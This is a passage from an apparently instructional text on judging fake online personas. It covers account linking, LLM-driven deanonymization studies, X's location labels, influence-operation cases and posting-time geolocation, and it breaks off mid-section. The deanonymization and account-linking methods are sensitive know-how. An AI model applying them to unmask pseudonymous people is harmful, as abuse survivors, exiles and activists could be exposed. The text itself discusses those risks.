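Reused contact details come next, since an email address, phone number or web domain usually has one holder. In *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015) ran a list of email addresses through several networks' "friend finder" tools and found 4,182 pairs of Twitter and Facebook accounts that shared an address. Platforms restrict such lookups, so outsiders normally see only the details a persona publishes. Different people can also share details for innocent reasons, as when a charity's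 volunteers all give the office number.

A photograph shared by two profiles is good evidence that they are one persona if it appears nowhere else, but poor evidence if it is also in a stock library, where two unrelated people could have found it. An AI-generated portrait usually has no other source, so the same one on two accounts suggests that one operator used it twice or that one account copied the other. Different pictures are very weak evidence against a match, since only 8% of people in Goga and colleagues' sample had matching profile photos on Twitter and Facebook.

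The value of a shared username depends on how rare it is. Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011), in *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?*, measured rarity as "surprisal", I(u) = −log₂ P(u), where P(u) is the probability that a person picks the username u. They estimated P(u) character by character from about 10 million eBay and Google usernames. If W people choose their names independently, the probability that two accounts with the identical name belong to one person is

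P(same) = 1 / ((W − 1) × P(u) + 1)

In a population of a billion, the probability that two accounts with the same username belong to one person is about 0.1% if the name has 20 bits of surprisal, 52% if it has 30, and 99.9% if it has 40. Finding "danaw" on two sites is therefore very weak evidence of a match, while finding "whitlock_buckeye_rn58" on both is strong evidence. The formula fails when the usernames were not chosen independently, as when an impersonator copies one. It also can't link the accounts of people who deliberately pick unrelated names.

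Matching biographies are weaker evidence of a single persona because many people share each detail. For 60% of the Twitter profiles that Goga and colleagues checked, somebody else on Facebook had exactly the same real name. Ordinary details can still identify one person when they occur together, and *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how harmless fragments from different sites, including reused nicknames and avatars, combine into a full profile. An AI-run persona's biographies match almost automatically because the operator supplies the same identity file for all its accounts. But an operator who builds fifty personas from one template will also produce similar biographies for supposedly different people.

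Shared content and writing habits are the weakest evidence on their own. For example, two strangers who use the same chatbot may end up with the same phrasing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that aims to make style more informative by giving a language model measured style features when it compares a text with candidate authors. Judging whether a persona's style is coherent is a separate step that comes after the accounts have been linked.

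### The trap in automated matching

Software can apply this kind of evidence to millions of profiles. A typical program scores how similar two profiles are and reports a match if the score is above some threshold. Suppose Dana's Facebook account has one true counterpart among 100,000 X accounts, and the program wrongly matches only 0.1% of the others. It will produce about 100 false matches and at most one true match, so any match it reports has roughly a 99% chance of being wrong. For a reported match to have a 95% chance of being right, the false-match rate would have to fall to about one in two million.

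Goga and colleagues showed that earlier researchers had missed this problem because they tested on small samples. Goga's team first took 850 people with accounts on both Twitter and Facebook and paired every Twitter profile in the sample with every Facebook profile. Standard classifiers compared the names, usernames, locations, photos and friends in each pair. The best classifier found over 90% of the true pairs (its recall), and 95% of the matches it reported were correct (its precision).

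The researchers then made the test resemble all of Facebook. For each Twitter profile, they used Facebook's search to add everyone with a similar name, an average of 320 candidates. A classifier that had been among the best in the small test now had a precision of 4.5%. After retraining, the best classifier could keep its precision at 95% only by abstaining on most people, and it found 19% of the true pairs.

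Recall is lower when people leave fields blank or fill them in differently. For a single attribute, recall equals the share of people who give it on both sites multiplied by the share of those whose answers agree. Of people with accounts on both Twitter and LinkedIn, 54% gave a location on both and 71% of those gave matching locations, so a search by location alone could find only about 39% of these people's second accounts. Precision is lower when strangers share attributes, which produces more false matches on bigger platforms.

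A better rule is to find the most similar candidate and accept it only if it is well ahead of the runner-up. This raised recall to 29% at the same precision, assuming each person had at most one Facebook profile. An operation that runs three Facebook accounts as Dana violates that assumption. Paid workers who chose from the ten most similar profiles did not do much better, matching 40% correctly and 4% wrongly.

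### What language models changed

The 2015 programs compared profile fields and did not read posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads them. Deanonymization here means connecting a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account by the same person.

The system first uses a language model to summarize the distinctive, lasting facts in a person's posts, such as a profession, a town or an unusual hobby. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar summaries close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates. A stronger model then reasons over this shortlist and picks the most likely match. Finally, the system scores or ranks its picks by confidence so that the user can discard the doubtful ones.

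The researchers ran three tests on accounts they already knew belonged to the same person. For one, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names and links from the Hacker News side and searched about 89,000 users for the right account. For the other two, they split each Reddit user's history in half and tried to match the halves. In one of these, the first half came from Reddit's largest film forum and the second from five specialist film forums. In the other, the halves were a year apart.

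The older method in the table adapts a 2008 attack by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews by giving extra weight to films that few people had rated.

| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
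| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, before and after a gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

In the LinkedIn test, 45.1% recall at 99% precision means about 445 correct links and four or five wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since the embedding search alone reached only 4.4% recall. The film test was hard because people had revealed little. Nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of these people and 48.1% of those with ten or more films in common.

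Larger candidate pools also reduce this system's performance less than they reduced that of the 2015 classifiers. Recall at 90% precision on the LinkedIn task fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers' rough projection for a million candidates is about 45%.

They also list reasons for caution. People who publish a link between their accounts are probably easier to find than people who hide one. Goga and colleagues had found this bias to be large. At 95% precision, their classifier found 50% of people who had listed their own accounts, against 19% of people drawn from the email list. Two halves of one Reddit history are also more alike than two accounts that someone keeps apart. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, though Lermen and colleagues note that more reasoning improved the results, which memorization alone would not explain.

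For investigators, a more serious limitation is that every account in the main tests had a counterpart to find. Most real X accounts called Dana Whitlock have no Facebook counterpart that matters to the case. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, in which π is the share of accounts that have a counterpart, R the share of those that the system links correctly, E the share that it links wrongly, and G the share of accounts without a counterpart for which it names somebody anyway:

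precision = πR / (πR + πE + (1 − π)G)

The researchers report that their system could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart. By the formula, G would then have to be no higher than about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 accounts without a counterpart, and a single wrong guess among them would have cut the precision to about 4%. Even with no wrong guesses, a sample that small cannot show that the true rate is one in a million, so this result is much less secure than those in the table.

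The tests also involved real people, and the researchers removed the busiest Reddit accounts to exclude bots. The results don't measure how well the method links invented personas.

### Later tests

No later study published by autumn 2026 seems to have repeated the account-linking tests, but several studied related problems. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests whether AI agents can link records in older public datasets such as AOL search logs and the Netflix ratings. In the closest follow-up, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify people from interviews.

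Wen and Li first went through 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Lermen and colleagues had identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, but they had picked scientists who discussed their past research. The gap suggests that success depends heavily on how much of a person's life is already public, although neither team could confirm its matches with certainty.

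For a test with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best five set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. When the researchers kept only the claims for which a model rated its own confidence "high" or "very high", the precision of the six strongest set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%.

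Filtering by a model's stated confidence works differently for different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's claims were correct 44% of the time when it rated its confidence "high" and 97% when it rated it "very high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" claims were correct 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it. A chatbot's confident answer that two accounts match is therefore weak evidence unless someone has measured how often that model is right on similar cases when it is that confident.

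Three models in the study identified 15% to 28% of the people without any web search, so part of their success came from what they had learned in training. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticizes earlier authorship research for using tests that relied on obvious cues and did not clearly separate the test texts from the training data.

### Same persona, same operator or impersonator

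Two accounts may be connected because they present the same persona, because one operator runs them as different personas, or because one impersonates the real person behind the other. Evidence of a connection does not by itself show which of these is true.

On 21 May 2016, protesters and counter-protesters faced each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston. A Facebook page called "Heart of Texas" had summoned one side, and a page called "United Muslims of America" the other. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran both pages (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026, *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*). The pages contradicted each other, but this was not persona inconsistency, because they never claimed to be the same organisation. An investigator who treated them as one persona because they shared an operator would have wrongly reported an inconsistency.

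Technical traces often show only that accounts probably share an operator, not that they are one persona. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) covers accounts that post through third-party apps. When the same pool of accounts posts through several of the same apps, one controller is a likely explanation. Sharing a home-made app used by forty accounts is much stronger evidence of a common operator than sharing a scheduling app with a million customers. Platforms often hide which app sent a post, so outsiders may not be able to check.

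Activity patterns are no better for identifying accounts that belong to the same persona. Tian and Rizoiu found six usable pairs of Internet Research Agency accounts with the same username on Twitter and Reddit, and the two accounts in a pair behaved no more alike than accounts paired at random, though six pairs are too few to rule out a resemblance. They also trained models to recognise the sequences of posts and pauses in four state-linked operations. The models distinguished all four from ordinary users but often failed to distinguish one operation from another.

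Impersonators cause the opposite problem, false matches, because a good copy has the same name, photograph and biography as the real account. Among 1.4 million random Twitter profiles, Goga and colleagues found 18,662 that had at least one near-double on the same platform. Not all of these were impersonations, but matching software tends to link near-doubles either way. The five Bluesky accounts in Hui Bo's name would have scored well against his genuine account on X. Language models make comparing the writing less reliable here too, as the operators who posed as the Iranian activist showed.

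An impersonator has more trouble copying relationships. Investigators can check whether the older account links to the newer one, whether mutual friends interact with both, and whether the supposed owner has disowned either account. They can also ask the supposed owner directly.

### How a wrong link creates an inconsistency

Suppose that Dana's accounts had different portraits and that an investigator linked them by name alone. Suppose also that the Facebook account belongs to a retired nurse in Columbus, while the X and Instagram accounts belong to another Dana Whitlock, who lives in Manchester. Three of the oddities in the case would then have ordinary explanations. Manchester has trams, people there write "whilst" and "colour", and 2 to 10 a.m. in Ohio is 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. in Manchester.

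An investigator who wrongly links two people's accounts would report conflicts of location, timing and style that seem to confirm one another, though all three result from the same mistake. A large conflict between two accounts should therefore lower confidence in the link as well as confidence that the persona is genuine, unless the link rests on something that a namesake could not share.

Automated matching introduces a bias in the other direction, because a program that links accounts with matching biographies will tend to miss the personas whose accounts disagree, which are the ones an investigator most wants to find. The linked accounts will also agree on whatever the program used to match them, so a shared home town is not evidence of consistency if the program linked the accounts by home town. Both problems can be addressed by linking accounts on one kind of evidence, such as a cross-link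 or a rare username, and testing the persona on another.

### People who keep their accounts apart

Many genuine people have accounts that look like they belong to different personas. Goga and colleagues found that 7% of people known to have both a Twitter and a Facebook account had no public attribute that matched across the two. Some of these people will have been careless, but others will have separated their identities on purpose.

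A woman who has left a violent husband might use her own name on Facebook for her family and post on a support forum from a new account with a false name and town. Together, the accounts show conflicting locations, a thin history and an invented name, which an investigator could mistake for signs of a fake persona. Publishing the link between them may lead her husband to her. Lermen and colleagues list activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among the people who depend on their accounts staying unlinked. Their agent with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. They withheld their code because of the risk to such people, and Wen and Li withheld their transcripts.

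Wrongly linking accounts can harm people who have nothing to do with the case. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named another specific person 82% of the time. Goga and colleagues cite a lawsuit against Spokeo, a people-search company, over inaccurate information that had allegedly damaged a person's job prospects. Calling someone a foreign propagandist because of a shared name could do more damage.

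These risks are a reason to link only the accounts the investigation requires, and to avoid naming the person behind an account when showing that the persona is false would be enough. If the evidence fits a private individual hiding from someone as well as it fits an influence operation, the investigator should keep the link out of any public report.

### What to record before going on

For every pair of accounts, the investigator should record the evidence for the link, its strength, and which innocent explanations they considered and why they rejected or kept each one. The record should also state whether the evidence supports one persona, one operator or an impersonator. For Dana's Facebook and X accounts, it might read: "The accounts share a name and portrait. Neither links to the other, and the portrait was not found elsewhere. This is moderate evidence of one persona. The shared portrait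 makes a namesake unlikely, but someone may have copied her picture." If the only evidence is a shared name, the accounts are not yet linked, so there is no single persona to check for inconsistencies.

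## Comparing claimed and apparent location

Dana Whitlock's Facebook profile lists her home as Columbus, so evidence that places her elsewhere contradicts that claim. Many accounts don't claim a location. X places Doge Designer, an account with 1.7 million followers that praises Elon Musk and his companies, in India, but the account had never claimed to be American, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable* (2025). An investigator should therefore record what an account claimed, and where it made the claim, before looking for a conflict.

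Apparent location is where other evidence puts the person running the account. It has six main sources, and outsiders can see most of them.

| Source of apparent location | Who can see it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's country label | Anyone who opens an X profile | Recent travel, VPNs, errors by the platform |
| Countries of a Page's managers | Anyone, on Facebook Pages that display them | Hired staff, proxies |
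| App-store region | Anyone on X, when the panel shows it | An account or phone set up during a stay abroad |
| Network address | The platform, an AI company for its own users, governments with legal powers | Proxies and VPNs |
| Language variety | Anyone who reads the posts; an AI company also sees the prompts | Migration, schooling, text written by a model |
| Details in posts and photographs | Anyone | Old or borrowed pictures, invented local colour |

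A VPN (virtual private network) or proxy passes a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so the platform records that computer's address instead of the person's. X derives its country label from network addresses, so a match between an account's label and its network address counts as only one piece of evidence.

Platforms also hold traces that fit none of these rows. The Russian network behind the "International Burke Institute", the invented Israeli think tank, paid Meta for advertisements mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Dollars and euros are too common in online advertising to be much evidence of location. The quetzales are unusual, but they don't point to Russia any more than to Israel, and they may only reflect where an intermediary had a bank card.

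### X's country label

Until late 2025, X kept its own estimate of an account's country private. An earlier version of X's *How to change your country settings* describes a non-public setting for which the company may use IP addresses, GPS, and nearby wireless networks and phone masts. If X could not match a user to a country it served, it set the country to the United States.

Over the weekend of 22 November 2025, X began to show an estimate of the country or region where an account is based, in a panel called "About this account". The panel also shows the date the account joined, how often it has changed its username and, for many accounts, the national app store or app through which it connects. Some accounts carry a warning that the location may be wrong because the user seems to be on a VPN. X infers the location from "aggregated IP addresses", according to an explanation quoted by Social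 Media Today. X updates the location on a delayed and randomised schedule to protect privacy, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025), so a label may show where the user was some time ago.

Users can replace the country with a broader region, an option X intended for places that punish speech, but they cannot hide the location altogether. X exempts government accounts from the location display. A rumour still spread that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel, although X had never displayed a location for that account. The department replied that screenshots are easy to forge. An investigator should check the profile itself instead of relying on a screenshot.

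The panel immediately placed some popular accounts on American politics outside the United States. *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that MAGA NATION, which had "America First" in its biography and more than 400,000 followers, was listed in a non-EU country in Eastern Europe. An account called @American was listed in Pakistan. The BBC's *How X's new location feature exposed big US politics accounts* describes TRUMP_ARMY_, listed in India with over half a million followers, and a self-described "proud Democrat" listed in Kenya with 52,000. President Trump had just shared one of TRUMP_ARMY_'s posts.

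The BBC could not check X's data, but some account holders in effect confirmed it. TRUMP_ARMY_ changed its biography to describe its owner as an Indian who loves America. An Ivanka Trump fan account, which X placed in Nigeria, had earlier posted about voting for the president. After the panel appeared, it posted that some people outside the United States genuinely support Trump's movement. The evidence in these two cases is stronger than in those that rely on the label alone.

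### The label's errors

X also put people in the wrong country. Hank Green, an American YouTuber and author, appeared in Japan. Three NBC journalists found that their labels showed places they had recently visited. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report in *'Based in Russia'* that the official Euronews account appeared in the United States and, a few days later, in France. They also describe Russian war bloggers whom X placed in Ireland. One of them, Maryana Naumova, had just posted clips purportedly showing her in the Russian town of Gorodets, and X warned that she might be using a VPN. Russia blocks many social media platforms, so Russians often need a VPN to post on X.

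Misreading the label has led to false accusations. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", including one that X labelled as connected through the British app store. Its owner then posted a video of himself among tents and said he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, for a master's degree in London. If he set up his account or phone while he was there, the label was correct but didn't show that he was lying about living in Gaza.

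X's head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted to "a few rough edges". Within hours X removed the country in which each account was created, because the data for old accounts was unreliable, and blamed other errors on an older database. Bier promised accuracy of "nearly 99.99%" after an upgrade, then claimed nearly 99.9% on 24 November, while the BBC reported his figure as 99%.

The differences between Bier's figures matter because most people who say they are in the United States are there. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, examined 261,250 accounts that claimed an American location and followed American politics, and found 4,100 whose label contradicted the claim. If X wrongly placed 1% of the 261,250 abroad, that would produce about 2,600 contradictions, more than half of those found. An error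 rate of 0.1% would produce about 260, and 0.01% about 26. Depending on which of Bier's figures is right, the contradictions could be mostly errors or almost all real differences in location.

X has not published its method for locating accounts. Philipp Darius, who studies digital governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that nobody outside X can test the data without access to that method. He also warned that a cluster of accounts in one country may only show where a large VPN provider keeps its servers. If the panel still uses the old rule that assigned unresolved accounts to the United States, an American label might sometimes mean only that X could not locate the account, and that error would be harder to notice.

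### What a mismatch goes with

Chuai and colleagues have done the main study of the panel so far. They used lists of accounts collected before the panel existed, so nobody had yet changed a profile to match it. They compared the 4,100 accounts whose claimed location differed from the panel's label with 4,100 randomly chosen accounts whose claimed location matched it, and collected 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies.

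Before the panel appeared, the mismatched accounts were newer and had fewer followers. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to carry the VPN warning and about 15 points more likely to have changed their username. They were no more left- or right-leaning than the other accounts, and posted less toxic material. They posted more about cryptocurrency and more content that looked like scams, but these differences were only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Overall, the mismatched accounts looked at least as much like cross-border fraud as like foreign political influence.

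Journalists had found that most of the exposed accounts had the blue tick, which X sells and which lets users earn money from their posts. In the larger sample, mismatched accounts were about 10 percentage points less likely to have it. The two findings are compatible because the journalists looked at prominent accounts, which have the most to gain from paying.

X labels Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands separately from the United States, so 41 of the 4,100 mismatches were people who had correctly claimed to be in the United States. Another 1,079 accounts were in Europe and 644 in North America outside the United States, places where many Americans move. A further 1,069 were in Asia and 915 in Africa.

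The researchers used the accounts' locations as an indirect test of intent. Over the fourteen weeks after the panel's launch, mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the matching accounts' trend. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, but about 1% for those in Europe, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the accounts that posted less were mainly those misrepresenting themselves on purpose, since Americans are less likely to have moved to Lagos than to London.

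The conclusion is plausible, but an American who really had moved to Lagos might also attract more suspicion than one in London, and post less for that reason. The researchers found that replies pointing out a mismatch became more common but stayed rare, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. They also found that X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts and 14 of the others. However, 97% of the mismatched accounts had not been suspended, and the data do not show whether the suspensions came before or after the label. The researchers advise treating a mismatch as a sign of risk that needs context, not as grounds for enforcement.

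Only one of the 4,100 accounts carried the label "Russian Federation". Russian operators are well known for posing as Americans, so the panel probably does not show them as being in Russia. Some may appear under "Eastern Europe (Non-EU)" or use a VPN. The sample was also not designed to measure how common they are.

### "Trolling Stone"

Facebook has for some years listed the countries from which people manage certain Pages, and in one of OpenAI's cases that list contradicted the Pages' claimed location. Six Facebook Pages posed as news outlets in Argentina. Their operators registered all six on 14 and 15 October 2025, and one, "El Horizonte", gave an editorial address in Argentina. Facebook displayed managers' locations for four of the six. Three had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, and the fourth had managers in Pakistan and Uruguay.

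The Pages mixed general news with articles defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine authorities had arrested. The users behind them had ChatGPT translate Russian texts into Argentine Spanish. Other users generated comments on the articles. Some of these comments attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had reported on Rudnev, so OpenAI called the operation "Trolling Stone".

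An Argentine reader would have learned little from the language about where the managers were. Argentine Spanish has its own verb forms and vocabulary, and a contractor in Pakistan would once have needed a local writer to get them right. ChatGPT supplied them on request, and it could have added local details just as easily. But it had no influence on Facebook's public record of where the managers connected from, which is consistent with OpenAI's assessment that parts of the activity very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. The agreement between the two companies' evidence makes the case stronger than a single location label would, although OpenAI's investigators had seen the Facebook listings and may have given them some weight.

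Managers in Uruguay alone would have proved little, since the country borders Argentina and its people speak very similar Spanish. Managers in Pakistan and Armenia are harder to explain for a local paper, though a real publisher might hire cheap staff abroad to run its social media. The prompts settled the matter, because users asked ChatGPT to help with instructions that set a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account, and to translate others on making the accounts look convincing.

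Even so, the listed countries did not show who was behind the campaign. OpenAI linked the Pakistani activity to a for-hire actor and did not name a client. The Pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional Argentine outlets published some of the campaign's articles, so OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale. In another OpenAI case, "No Bell", Facebook's listings also showed that some Pages posing as African news outlets had managers in Russia and Ukraine.

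### "Silver Lining Playbook"

In other cases only an AI company can see the conflict. In a case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", a supposed Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting emailed Americans to offer paid consultations. It had a website, since taken offline, and some LinkedIn profiles that matched its "Our Team" page, but its staff wrote their prompts in mainland Simplified characters.

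The users reached ChatGPT through VPNs, so their network addresses were poor evidence of their location, but a VPN does not change the characters a person types. One account drafted an email in the name of a public relations organisation in Shanghai, which fits a mainland office better than a Hong Kong one.

These are small discrepancies, and neither the characters nor the users' working hours ruled out a genuine Hong Kong firm. OpenAI's suspicion rested more on the users' requests for emails that flattered the recipient, offered easy and confidential work, and moved the conversation quickly to a video call. One user also asked how to install software that swaps faces live on video. OpenAI saw a possible recruitment attempt by a foreign intelligence service, which makes the case closer to espionage than to an influence operation. It could not establish whether the users sent the emails and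 found no sign that anyone had replied.

### The Iranian network behind American addresses

Anyone could see the foreign connection in "Trolling Stone", but the Iranian network Meta reported in 2026 left no such trace. Its 35 accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and the American and Canadian IP addresses they used all belonged to proxies or hosting services. A country label based on IP addresses would therefore have matched their claimed locations or, at worst, placed some of them in Canada.

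Meta still concluded that the operators were in Iran. It said in one sentence that the people behind the network tried to conceal their identity, but that its investigation "found links to actors in Iran". The case came from an internal investigation, whereas the Burke Institute case came from information that OpenAI had shared. Meta did not describe the links, which might have included a login without the proxy, a device shared with an older network or a revealing recovery address. Since the network addresses were all North American, at least some of the evidence must have come from elsewhere.

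Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution largely on trust. Meta attributed the operation only to "actors in Iran", who could be government employees, contractors or volunteers. US officials went further and attributed the AI-run Iranian campaign, very probably the same one, to the Iranian state. Meta told Axios that it had given information about the operation to American law enforcement, which may be able to check what the public cannot. The operators also sent private messages to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations. None of these proposals succeeded, and Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate".

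Hiding a location can also leave evidence. Meta recognised that the addresses belonged to proxies or hosting services, whereas a graphic designer in Atlanta would more often connect through a home broadband or mobile company. But many real people use VPNs, so this justifies only mild suspicion. Darius expects more operators to route their traffic through the United States, and notes that platforms watch American addresses more closely and run extra checks on them.

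A proxy can change the address an account appears to connect from without changing the record of which app it used. The BBC found accounts with Scottish names that posted almost entirely in favour of independence. X placed them in the Netherlands but also showed that they had connected through an Iranian Android app. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Michigan Public that his team had long suspected Iran of running such accounts. The app record was useful because it came from a different source than the address and supported this existing suspicion. Linvill thinks this is the right way to use such data, and expects operators to learn to create accounts that appear Western from the start.

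Meta traced another network, which promoted Russian interests in France and the Sahel, to freelancers in France and Spain who were probably working for Russians who wanted to obscure its origin. A French or Spanish location would have been accurate for those freelancers. Meta linked a different network, which campaigned for military support to Ukraine, to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. A location record at best shows where somebody is working, which may not be where the money or instructions come from.

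### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Travel is the simplest innocent reason for a mismatch, as the three NBC journalists discovered, and checking again a few weeks later will often show whether it applies. Emigration can explain a mismatch that lasts longer. A woman who moved from Ohio to Rotterdam may never have updated her profile, or may still think of Columbus as home. Old posts about the move, or friends who mention it, can support that explanation.

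People also use VPNs for work, for privacy or because their government blocks the site. Exiles have the strongest reasons to conceal where they are, because their safety can depend on it. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) argues that X should turn off location disclosure or let users opt out, because governments pursue critics who have fled abroad.

An organisation's claimed and apparent locations can differ whenever it hires staff elsewhere. An American charity whose social media manager lives in Manila will appear to be in the Philippines, although the charity is still the one posting.

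Many of the accounts that drew the most attention were run for money. X pays eligible users according to the engagement on their posts and requires at least five million views in three months. Linvill pointed out that an influencer who passes for American earns more than one who is openly Indian or Russian. Someone running a patriotic fan page from Lagos may be deceiving followers for advertising revenue, with no wish to sway an election. Such a persona is fake, but it would be a mistake to call it an influence operation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported no evidence that the accounts exposed in November 2025 had links to foreign governments.

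A mismatch therefore suggests only that somebody probably runs the account from outside the place it claims. How probable this is depends on the details. Suppose X's panel places Dana in the Netherlands for three months without a VPN warning, while she posts daily about what she has just seen in Columbus. Travel or an outdated profile would no longer explain the conflict, and the tram in her Instagram photograph would be consistent with the Dutch location. The investigator could reasonably report that the persona's claimed location is false, but would still not know whether a government, a marketing firm or a private individual runs the account.

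If the panel placed her in the United States, the investigator would learn much less. Most genuine residents of Columbus would have that label, but so might a persona run from Tehran through an American proxy. A match between claimed and apparent location is therefore weak evidence that a persona is genuine, especially against operators with the money and patience to arrange one.

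## Comparing posting times

A proxy changes the network address that a platform records, but not when the operator sleeps. Posting times are therefore evidence of location that does not depend on X's country label or Facebook's list of Page managers, and anyone who can read the posts can collect their times. "Dana Whitlock" is busiest on X between two and ten in the morning, Ohio time. In winter, those hours are 10:00 to 18:00 in Moscow, which are normal office hours.

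### Building an activity profile

An activity profile gives the share of an account's posts that falls in each hour of the day. Investigators build it in UTC, the world's reference time, so that they can compare accounts on different platforms. They count the posts in each of the 24 hours and divide each count by the total:

P(h) = c_h / (c_0 + c_1 + … + c_23)

Here c_h is the number of posts in hour h. An account with 300 posts, 30 of them between 14:00 and 15:00 UTC, has P(14) = 0.1.

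They then look for the quiet window, the longest run of hours with few or no posts, which for most people is the night. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, examined Reddit forums devoted to particular places and found that activity was lowest at about 4 a.m. local time in virtually every time zone. This gives a simple rule for estimating how far an account's time zone is from UTC. If the quietest hour in UTC is h_min, then

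offset = ((4 − h_min + 12) mod 24) − 12

where "mod 24" means the remainder after dividing by 24. A profile that is lowest at 10:00 UTC gives −6, which is Chicago's offset in winter.

A more accurate method compares posting activity across all 24 hours with profiles of known regions and picks the closest match. La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web*, applied this to forums whose visitors hide their network addresses. They built a profile of each forum from the times of all its posts and matched it to profiles of users from known regions on ordinary websites.

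Matching requires a measure of how different two profiles are. A suitable one is the earth mover's distance. It treats each profile as 24 piles of earth and measures the least work that would turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the share of posts moved multiplied by the number of hours it moves. Because hours run in a circle, earth can move in either direction past midnight. If F_P(h) is the running total P(0) + … + P(h), and F_Q(h) is the same for the other profile, the distance is

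EMD(P, Q) = min over k of Σ |F_P(h) − F_Q(h) − k|, summed over the 24 hours

The constant k accounts for posting activity moved across midnight, and the result is in hours. Della Negra's team used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the two profiles hour by hour and ignores how far apart the hours are. The earth mover's distance is small for a bedtime one hour late and large for one eight hours late.

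### How accurate the method is

Della Negra and colleagues tested several methods on 1,134 place-based forums with known time zones. They used a fifth of the forums as references, estimated the time zones of the rest, and repeated this ten times with different references. Matching whole profiles gave the exact offset for 74% of forums, with an average error of 0.48 hours. The 4 a.m. rule gave the exact offset for only 22%, but its average error was just over an hour. Random guesses weighted by how common each time zone was were right 13% of the time and had an average error of 4.63 hours.

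By comparison, the researchers describe La Morgia's evaluation as limited and qualitative, since it covered only four forums.

Among the largest errors, the forum about Pyongyang was placed in the wrong time zone because North Koreans can't post there and foreigners do. The forum about the Vatican was also misplaced, since tourists and other outsiders write most of it. A few other apparent errors came from wrong reference data. The researchers' mapping software had placed the forum for Florence in South Carolina, while the posting times correctly put it in Italy. Posting times show where posters are, even when they write about somewhere else, which is what an investigator of personas wants to know.

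These results apply to crowds, however. A single persona may belong to an insomniac or night-shift worker, whose unusual hours would be averaged out in a forum's profile. Della Negra's team make no claims about individual users, and say that extending the method to them would take substantially more data per person.

A time zone also covers many countries. Moscow, Istanbul and Nairobi all keep UTC+3, and in its 2026 report Anthropic found Russian operators as well as operators in Turkey and Kenya. Posting during office hours at UTC+3 would not distinguish them, just as business hours could not distinguish Hong Kong from mainland China in OpenAI's "Silver Lining Playbook" case.

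### A persona in Chicago

Suppose a persona claims to live in Chicago and has accounts on two platforms. An investigator has linked the accounts through a rare username and profiles the posting times of both over the same winter weeks.

| Account | Quiet window in UTC | In Chicago (UTC−6) | At UTC+6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 05:00–13:00 | 23:00–07:00 | 11:00–19:00 |
| Second | 17:00–01:00 | 11:00–19:00 | 23:00–07:00 |

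The first account's posting times fit someone in Chicago who sleeps eight hours a night. The second account posts throughout the Chicago night and stops from late morning until early evening. Those would be normal sleeping hours in Bangladesh or the Russian city of Omsk, both at UTC+6.

If each account spreads its posts evenly over its 16 active hours, the earth mover's distance between them is 4 hours, because half of the posts have to move by 8 hours. This is the largest possible distance between two profiles of this shape. A one-hour difference in bedtime would give a distance of 0.5 hours. Applying the 4 a.m. rule to the middle of each quiet window gives UTC−5 and UTC+7. Both estimates are an hour off, about the error that Della Negra's team found for that rule, but they are still twelve hours apart.

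The two quiet windows do not overlap, so at least one account is usually active at any hour. One person writing all the posts by hand would have no regular time to sleep. Night work is a poor explanation, because a Chicago nurse on the night shift might sleep from 11:00 to 19:00, but she would then be silent on both accounts.

Several innocent explanations remain:

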